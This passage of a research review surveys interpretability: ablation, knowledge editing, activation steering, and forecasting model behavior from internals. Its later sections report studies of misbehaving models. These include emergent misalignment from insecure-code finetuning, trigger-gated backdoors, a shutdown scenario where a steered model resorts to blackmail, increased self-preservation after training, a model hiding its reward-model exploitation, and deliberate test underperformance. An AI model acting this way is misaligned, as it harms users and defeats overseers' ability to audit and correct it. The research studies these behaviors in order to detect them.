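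Subramanian and colleagues found no effect in five more models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose the weights in those models by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for weights that produce extreme activations. The five models may therefore have super weights that choosing by size missed.

Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, similarly reported that disabling only 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's language ability.

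Changing a weight that can ruin a model is not necessarily a good way to control the model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, a smaller model, on multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the same as guessing among four answers. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

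*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch restored about 93% of the lost performance through a different, more distributed circuit instead of recreating the missing weight.

Removing one part of a network can have almost no effect, or it can destroy every ability at once. Either result is weak evidence of what a particular behavior depends on.

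### When parts interact

Suppose a behavior involves two parts, A and B, and has a score of 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Either part may be enough by itself, or the behavior may need both:

| Working parts | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An ablation study starts from the intact network in the top row. If either part is enough to produce the behavior, removing A or B alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but removing both abolishes the behavior. A patching study that restores parts in a damaged run starts from the bottom row. In the same network, restoring either part alone brings back the whole behavior, so each looks like the sole cause. If both parts are needed, removing either one abolishes the behavior, and restoring only one does nothing.

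To measure the interaction between A and B, researchers take the score with both parts, subtract the scores with only A and only B, and add the score with neither. The result is zero if the effects simply add. Here it is −1 when either part is enough and +1 when both are needed.

Removing parts one at a time leaves out the last of the four runs. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much information this loses in an idealized network where parts affect one another linearly. A cubic formula for how two parts jointly affect the output has 10 coefficients, and single-part patching can determine 7 of them. With five parts, the formula has 56 coefficients, and single-part patching can determine only 16.

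Kadu and colleagues then measured interactions in a GPT-2 small circuit that picks which of two people to name next. If the text mentions Mary and John and then says "John gave a drink to", the circuit supplies "Mary". Attention heads called Name Movers copy a name to the output, and other heads steer them away from the repeated name. Changing one of these other heads typically altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.6% of its usual size, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17%. A second experiment on 24 new prompts also found small interactions.

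These effects combined almost additively in the final score, but Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output during each test. The other heads are known to work by changing that output, so the result does not show that the heads operate independently.

Testing every pair of parts is impractical in a large network. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 100 billion pairs, and testing them all would still miss a behavior that any one of three parts can produce alone.

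### Checking the methods against real cells

Biologists have disabled thousands of genes in real cells, so researchers who study networks trained on gene activity can compare what they find inside the networks with known biology. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes this comparison for two such networks, scGPT and Geneformer.

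Kendiukhov tested whether effects add by summing the effects of patching components one at a time and comparing the sum with the total effect. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the two differed by more than measurement error could explain. After allowing for that error, the median gap was 73% of the total effect. In the example with two interchangeable parts, the gap would be 100%, because the separate effects sum to 0 and the total effect is 1.

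This departure from additivity is much larger than the one Kadu and colleagues found, but they ran a narrower test, on pairs of heads with one output fixed. Kendiukhov also notes that 16 comparisons are a small sample. The size of the gap may be quite different in language models.

Other researchers had used attention in these networks to infer which genes regulate which. If a head draws heavily on gene A when it processes gene B, A may regulate B. Kendiukhov checked such links against experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of 280 genes in leukemia cells. The score was the chance of ranking a gene that responded above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Geneformer's attention scored 0.704, and simple correlations between genes scored 0.703. The best predictor was how much each gene's activity normally varies, which scored 0.881 without any network.

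Kendiukhov also removed the 50 attention heads, out of 324, that best matched a database of known gene regulation. The score barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This suggests that the heads that look most meaningful to a biologist matter least, but the test may be flawed. The starting score equals the score for attention in layer 13, and the heads that best match known regulation tend to be in late layers. If the score came from layer 13, removing heads in later layers could not have affected it. Consistent with this, removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged.

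Features found by a sparse autoencoder gave more encouraging results. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports switching off 50 Geneformer features with clear biological labels, one at a time. For the median feature, this disturbed the model's predictions for genes that matched the label 2.36 times as much as its predictions for other genes. For 12% of the features, the ratio was above 10. A ratio of 2.36 is still not very selective, since if 5% of genes match a label, only about 11% of the total disturbance falls on them.

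### What an edit does to other facts

ROME's formula also shows how an edit can spread. For another subject with key k, the change in the memory's output is the intended change multiplied by

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The edited subject has s = 1. If another Seattle landmark has s = 0.3, it receives 30% of the change meant for the Space Needle.

An edit should change some related answers. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but nothing in the formula ensures this. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduced new facts through short stories and tested models on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The stories helped with every dataset and training method tested. The models did no worse on a broad exam of general knowledge, but they gradually lost some earlier edits as new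 ones were added.

Small side effects can accumulate. Suppose each edit changes an unrelated fact by 2% of a full edit, in a random direction. After 5,000 edits, the combined change is typically 0.02 × √5,000, or about 1.4 full edits, which could easily overwrite the fact.

Benchmarks from 2026 show that many editors break down under repeated use. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model's scores on several general language tasks fell to near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT (ROME's successor), PRUNE, or RECT. Another editor, AlphaEdit, was much steadier. In *HiEdit* (2026), PRUNE and RECT scored 0.0 after 8,000 edits. Scores can also fall much earlier. With the editor proposed in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), one model's overall score fell from 67% after 20 consecutive edits to 59% after 40.

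Testing an edited model on unrelated facts may not reveal the damage from editing. *LOKI* (2026) reports that the editing methods that best preserved such facts still worsened perplexity by at least 47% after multiple edits, meaning the models became worse at predicting ordinary text.

Newer editors last much longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes tests with up to 2 million edits. All these results come from papers that introduce a new editor, so the older editors may not have been tuned as carefully. Still, *MetaKE* and *HiEdit* both report that PRUNE and RECT fail within thousands of edits.

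Another approach keeps editable knowledge separate from the rest of the network. *EngramEdit* (2026) presents a method for models with a separate memory for short sequences of words. The method changes only selected entries in that memory and penalizes large changes to entries that many texts use. After 5,000 edits, the model retained over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score on one task fell more than on the others.

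## Steering a model through its activations

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, unlike editing methods such as ROME, which modify them. A developer adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations while it runs. They can change the vector's strength between prompts or stop adding it at any time.

### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually start with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a polite and a rude reply to the same question. They run the model on all the texts and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

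v = (average h for polite texts) − (average h for rude texts)

Here h is the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. In later runs, the researchers replace it with

h′ = h + αv

The replies should become more polite when α is positive and ruder when it is negative. Sometimes a single pair is enough. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added the difference while the model completed a sentence that began "I hate you because", the completion was affectionate.

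Averaging over more pairs brings the vector closer to the intended direction. Suppose the intended difference has a length of 1 in every pair, and each pair also differs in unrelated ways that add a length of 3 in a random direction. The vector from one pair then has a cosine of about 0.32 with the intended direction. Averaging 100 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to about 0.3 and raises the cosine to 0.96. But averaging cannot remove an unwanted difference that all the pairs share. If the polite replies are also longer, the vector will make replies longer too, much as ancestry can produce false associations in a GWAS.

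Researchers can also use the direction of a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, or train a vector directly to make the intended kind of text more likely.

### Why one direction can move thousands of neurons

Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the numbers in the residual stream, h, by its own weights, w, and adds up the results. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, to h, which changes that sum from w·h to w·h + α(w·v), ignoring the rescaling between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added halfway through the model reaches more than 200,000 neurons. The sum changes a lot for neurons whose weights line up with v and only a little for most others. The researcher does not need to know which neurons are involved, because training has already set their weights. Steering along a well-aligned direction can therefore control a behavior that no single neuron controls.

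The benefit of increasing α is limited, because the network rescales the running total to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 and the push is perpendicular to it. If the standard size is 1, the two parts have these lengths after rescaling:

| Length of the push | Push after rescaling | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
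| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Increasing the push from 10 to 30 strengthens the intended signal by only a third but more than halves the signal from everything else the model has computed about the prompt. Very strong steering therefore tends to produce repetition or nonsense.

### Anthropic's 2024 test

Golden Gate Claude demonstrated steering with one feature. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a more systematic test on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views and varied the strength of each from −20 to 20. They measured the model's general knowledge with two exams, and its biases and political opinions with multiple-choice questions.

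Exam accuracy held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features.

Within the range, many effects matched the features' labels. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising a feature for left-wing ideologies by the same amount reduced them by 47%. But the anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it does not appear to activate on text about immigration. The immigration feature increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

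Steering with a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Someone relying on the label might have expected gender bias to fall, and would probably not have checked age bias. Anthropic explains that a feature's label describes the texts on which it activates, which may not match its effect on the output.

A feature labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" gave the most encouraging result. At a strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without making the model's answers on the bias test less accurate, but it lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%.

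The test covered 29 features out of millions, and the results were noisy because the researchers estimated accuracy from 10 sampled answers per question. In a preliminary comparison on the political questions, written instructions were about as effective and as selective as steering.

### Steering compared with prompting and finetuning

AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2025, compared steering with written instructions and finetuning on a larger scale. Each method had to make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers to ordinary requests, such as writing a poem. The benchmark covered 500 concepts. Another AI model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency (f), on how well it followed the request (r) and on whether it included the concept (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

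score = 3 / (1/f + 1/r + 1/c)

The score is zero if any of the ratings is zero. A model that keeps mentioning baseball but never writes the poem therefore gets nothing. These are the approximate averages for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with steering at two layers in each:

| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Written instruction in the prompt | 0.89 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.62 |
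| One direction trained on examples | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.17 |

Since the lowest possible score above zero is 1, an average of 0.17 means at most 17% of the answers were even minimally acceptable on all three ratings. The choice of direction also matters a great deal. In the table, a trained direction scored more than twice as high as one computed as a difference between averages, although both methods push the activations along a single line.

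SAE features steer a model better when researchers choose them more carefully. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled the features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts by topic. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and mainly on those posts. They then dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the output. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas by their account AxBench had used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained behind prompting.

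That comparison somewhat favors SAEs because the method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags. It therefore tests concepts that the SAE represents well, whereas a developer usually needs a particular concept. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen only for matching a tag often caused the model to write about that topic. This suggests that some of the poor results in AxBench came from bad labels.

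Jørgensen and Hansen also consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training helps explain the result, but it gives developers no reason to choose steering when an instruction works. Steering is more useful when a model might ignore the instruction or behave differently because of it.

### Variation between inputs and between models

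Steering can work on average and still fail on many prompts. Suppose it shifts a model's preference by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2 units across prompts. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the preference moves in the wrong direction on about 31% of prompts.

Braun and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one. Tan and colleagues (2024) had earlier traced some of the variation between inputs to superficial biases, such as whether the intended answer was option A or option B.

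Braun and colleagues also found that researchers can predict which vectors will work, before steering with them, by checking whether the differences between the paired examples point in similar directions. If they do, their average represents something they share, and steering tends to succeed. Otherwise, the average may represent none of them well.

Steering results from one model may not carry over to another. Da Silva and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Earlier studies of these methods had used a few models. Many of the models showed no improvement with steering, and some performed worse.

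Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They could find recognizable features and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They used a much smaller model and different SAEs, so their findings do not show that Anthropic's results were wrong.

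Ronge and colleagues also point out that researchers use steering both to control models and to confirm that they have labeled a feature correctly. In one of Anthropic's examples, amplifying a feature for transit infrastructure changed the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". This supports the label, but someone who tries many features and steering strengths will find some striking examples even if most labels are poor guides to behavior.

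### Adjusting the push to the situation

A fixed push affects every word, including those where nothing needs to change. Developers can reduce the side effects by making the strength depend on the model's current state, so that α becomes

α = u·h

where u is a second list of numbers that determines when to push and how hard.

An AI system recently arrived at a method of this kind. In a 2026 blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They told Astra that the model might be getting stuck in loops but did not explain how to fix this. Astra confirmed the looping, wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction for looping. It then changed some of the model's weights without training, and the model's math scores improved significantly. The researchers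 presented this as evidence that AI systems would soon optimize neural networks by reasoning directly about their weights.

In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit is mathematically equivalent to steering the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. ROME's edits to facts have the same form. When they trained the part that determines the strength, the edit worked even better. They also found that Astra's short artificial examples gave a much better direction than the small model's real answers to math problems. Astra had therefore combined known techniques cleverly, without needing to know what each weight does.

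### When more of a vector is not more of the same

Steering is harder to predict because changing a vector's strength, α, can change which behavior it produces, and the effects of different vectors don't always add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found both problems in common language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but adding both produced a third, unrelated behavior.

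Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce a response that appears at one strength and disappears at another. Let x be the distance that the activations have moved along the steering direction, and suppose a later layer computes

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

The group's output is 0 until x reaches 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, then falls to 0 when x is 3 and stays there. Several such groups of neurons, responding at different distances, could give one direction several unrelated effects.

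One objection is that Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, and vectors built from contrasting texts might rarely do so. Hewitt replies that trained vectors steer better than differences between averages, and that nobody has given a clear definition of a "natural" vector that would exclude the counterexamples. The experiments do not show how common such behavior is, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But a developer who has tested a vector at one strength should not assume that doubling the strength doubles the effect, or that two vectors that are safe separately are safe together.

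### Predicting what a feature will do

Anthropic's 2024 test showed that the texts on which a feature activates are a poor guide to its effects. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner looked for a better guide in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that seemed to represent "green". Both activated on the same word of the prompt and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

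The two features differed in which later features they influenced. To measure this influence, the researchers started with the virtual weight, V, which is how strongly the direction that feature A adds to the residual stream activates a later feature B. A large virtual weight can still be irrelevant if the two features are rarely active together. They therefore used a measure called TWERA, which takes this into account:

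TWERA = V × (average of a × b) / (average of b)

Here a and b are the activations of the two features, averaged over a large collection of text. The fraction is the average activation of A, with more weight on texts where B is strongly active. For instance, a virtual weight of 0.8 with an average of 0.01 gives a product of only 0.008, while a smaller virtual weight of 0.3 with an average of 2 gives 0.6.

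By this measure, the feature that had no effect on the answer about grass mainly influenced features for hex color codes, the six-character codes that web designers use. The researchers reasoned that it should affect answers to questions about these codes. When they suppressed the feature and asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when the researchers suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

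(rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. The results depended on what information Claude had about each feature:

| Information | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words the feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
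| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing would rank the correct feature third out of five on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.8, and 0.355 to about 2.4. The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the connections helped only modestly. The researchers made the test hard by choosing features that looked alike, and 10 groups is a very small sample. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that we can often predict from a good label which topic a feature will promote. It is much harder to predict which of several similar features will change the answer to one particular prompt.

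The connections were also informative when Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Most of the features were connected to later features about discussing desperation, and only one had connections that suggested acting on it. That feature was the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

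### Steering with single neurons

Each neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, so the second part of Shone and Dunlap's study tested whether a developer could use these lists as steering vectors without training anything. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. The chosen neurons steered behavior about as well as trained methods. They also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.

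Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study what further training (finetuning) changes, and found that it reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. They then examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can therefore fail every test question on a subject while the facts remain in its weights.

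### Which behaviors respond, and what developers know beforehand

Topics and simple styles are the easiest behaviors to steer. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tested this in Qwen3-1.7B with a tool that translates activations into words the model is likely to produce. Makwana ran the tool in reverse to calculate a steering vector from a few words related to a concept. The vectors worked very well for writing in capital letters or speaking in a strange manner, but they were unreliable and could cause hallucinations for complex behaviors that a few words cannot capture. The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that some broad behaviors, including refusal, also respond to very few directions. Researchers also use directions for personality traits, known as persona vectors, to forecast the effects of training.

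It is much less certain that steering changes only the intended behavior. A typical study measures the intended effect, the fluency of the text and perhaps general knowledge. Anthropic found the effect on age bias only because it ran every bias test on every feature, and even those tests covered very few of the model's behaviors.

Developers usually know the intended direction of the effect beforehand, since they choose the contrasting examples or read a feature's label. They almost always find the right strength by trial. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, tried strengths from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 for every feature. Developers also find most side effects by trial, although they can now partly anticipate failures from the similarity between example pairs and the connections between features.

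The largest trial-and-error search so far is the *Neuron Persona Library*. It pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were very strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, and were reduced if the reply was incoherent.

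Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the creators altered only which other prompts the computer processed at the same time, which should affect nothing except tiny rounding errors. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 that the creators retested appeared again. But the library covers only the question "Who are you?", and a neuron that produces a virus persona in reply may have a quite different effect on another prompt.

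## Predictions from internals and investigations of deployed models

### A narrow change with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The finetuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The result came as a surprise even though OpenAI had complete access to GPT-4o and anyone could download the Qwen model's weights.

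The effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same kind of code as teaching material, so insecure code alone does not explain it. Betley's group also trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

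Surprises like this still reach users. Anthropic discovered after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers may use a model's internals to explain behavior already observed, detect something its outputs have not revealed, or forecast what it will do. Only forecasts test whether internals allow the kind of prediction that control requires.

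### What OpenAI found inside the misaligned models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training a model on bad advice, on any of many subjects, has the same effect as training it on bad code. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

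They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after finetuning. They ran both versions on prompts that bring out the misalignment, picked 1,000 features whose activation had risen, and steered the original model with each one. Ten features had especially strong effects, and the strongest normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers.

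This suggests how a narrow flaw leads to broader ones. A model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text. Finetuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers, so the model also takes on that character's other habits.

The same feature could also be used to detect misalignment. The researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the usual misalignment test. That test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the usual test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

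That is good evidence that internals can reveal a problem before ordinary tests do, but nobody showed that the models trained on 5% bad data would have misbehaved in some other situation, so the early warning may have been a false alarm. The feature also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected the feature partly because it rose in some of those same models.

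The researchers acknowledge that they already knew which behavior to look for and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features by their change on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still in the top 100. An auditor with no suspicions would have had to recognize that those four mattered. Repairing the model did not require access to its internals, since further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers.

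### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a way for developers to identify problems before training. It uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, they compare its answers with the ones the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = average of v · (h_data − h_own)

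Here v is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, h_data is the model's activation for the answer in the dataset, and h_own is its activation for its own answer. If the dataset's answers lie further along v than the model's own, training should move the model in that direction. We subtract h_own because the prompts also affect the activations. Without the subtraction, a dataset of complaints from upset customers might score high for some trait even if its answers would teach the model nothing new.

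Chen's team found that datasets with a larger projection difference tended to produce more of the trait after training, and that the method could also flag individual examples. This counts as a forecast because it needs only the data and the model as it was before training. But it covers only traits for which someone has already built a vector, so it would miss an effect as unfamiliar as emergent misalignment was in early 2025 unless someone happened to be measuring a suitable trait.

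The method also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for four traits in OLMo-3-7B, where vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chatbot. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses persona vectors to audit open models, leaves open whether a model's whole map of traits survives finetuning.

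Developers can also use trait directions to monitor a training run. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that takes seven directions from the original model, runs 115 neutral prompts through each version saved during finetuning, and measures how far the activations have moved along each direction. The method detects changes rather than predicting them, but it could let a developer stop a bad run early.

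### Forecasts made before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast effects that people cannot see in the data. They used datasets that give a model a preference, for example for pandas, although people and AI models had removed every example that seemed related to it. Their method averages the original model's activations over the training examples and adds a multiple of that average to its activations while it answers a question such as "What is your favorite animal?" In effect, it turns the dataset into a steering vector. These were the results for Qwen3-14B:

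| Preference the data should create | Rate before training | Rate after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 30% | 26% |
| The United Kingdom | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 98% | 22% |
| New York City | 76% | 3% | 83% |

The forecast got the direction right in three cases and the size roughly right in two. For New York, it predicted a small rise in the preference, which instead almost vanished. The forecast still did better than searching for keywords or asking GPT-4o to read the data, neither of which found anything. But the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added vector and reported the best result, and a developer who had not yet trained the model might not know which strength would give the best forecast.

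Another approach lists what a dataset might teach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. They use an SAE to find concepts that are more common in the preferred answers. Even a slight imbalance can matter, because the ideal result of training against a reward is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

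where a smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally likely and equally good, but the scoring gives the one that mentions a goblin an extra 0.2. With β = 0.1, ideal training makes that answer e², or about seven, times as likely as the other.

If developers spot such a concept beforehand, they can subtract its contribution from the reward or remove the examples that carry it. Bhalla and colleagues tested several remedies by planting traits, including one they named "Goblin Weave", in a small part of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the remedies greatly reduced the planted traits, although deleting individual words worked less well for diffuse traits. Their method also led them to find that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak, a flaw nobody had planted. The list of concepts gives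 developers candidates to check, but they can't tell from it how strongly the model will learn each one.

Two other studies forecast the off-target effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses only unsteered runs to estimate a map M, which converts a push v at one layer into the resulting change at a later layer, and a direction r for each of 67 behaviors. The forecast change in a behavior is r · (Mv). *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that simple statistics can identify SAE features with few side effects before anyone steers with them. The predictions were strong in three models and weak in a fourth, Gemma-2-2B. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a developer would have to find them again for each new model.

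### Forecasts that do not need internals

Forecasts from a model's internals should be compared with forecasts made by reading its training data. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reads a dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehavior. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common each type of failure is and how often the model already shows it. The researchers tested the forecasts on datasets and models not used to fit the formula. Given one case where training caused a failure and one where it did not, the method gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. Leading AI models asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65% on this measure, where guessing would score 50%.

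The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behavior in open conversation. They could not run the method from *From Data to Behavior* on their full benchmark because it needs access to activations, and many of their test models were proprietary. It is therefore unclear whether internals would have improved the forecasts.

To make the task as hard as they could, Ye and colleagues built an automatic search for datasets that look ordinary but have effects a reader would not expect. The search found 6,575 of them. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers identified an effect 63% of the time and a leading AI model 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary data should be easier to judge, since the search selected for datasets that fool readers.

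It may be better still to train a different model on the same data. Hunter and colleagues trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. Some of the changes were worrying. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience made them more concerned with self-preservation. These are the correlations between several kinds of forecast and the measured changes after ordinary finetuning:

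| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Average change after training the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

The second row shows that much of the change had little to do with the trait the researchers were training. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, tended to drift back toward its state before it became a chatbot. A forecast from internals could therefore look successful just by predicting this drift. Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation between changes unexplained. The researchers also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

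### Blind audits

Auditors usually have a finished model and want to know what is wrong with it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can find out, in an exercise that Amodei cited in his essay. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The supposed biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases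 and conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. That team also lacked the model's weights and could only talk to it. The exercise therefore doesn't show how much the other teams gained from seeing the internals and how much from reading training documents that described the hidden biases. *AuditBench* also mentions a later exercise in which talking to models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

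### Translating activations into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which helped an auditor find the same hidden objective without the training data. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The other receives only the text and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the recreated activation, ĥ, close to the original, h, and researchers measure success as

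share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

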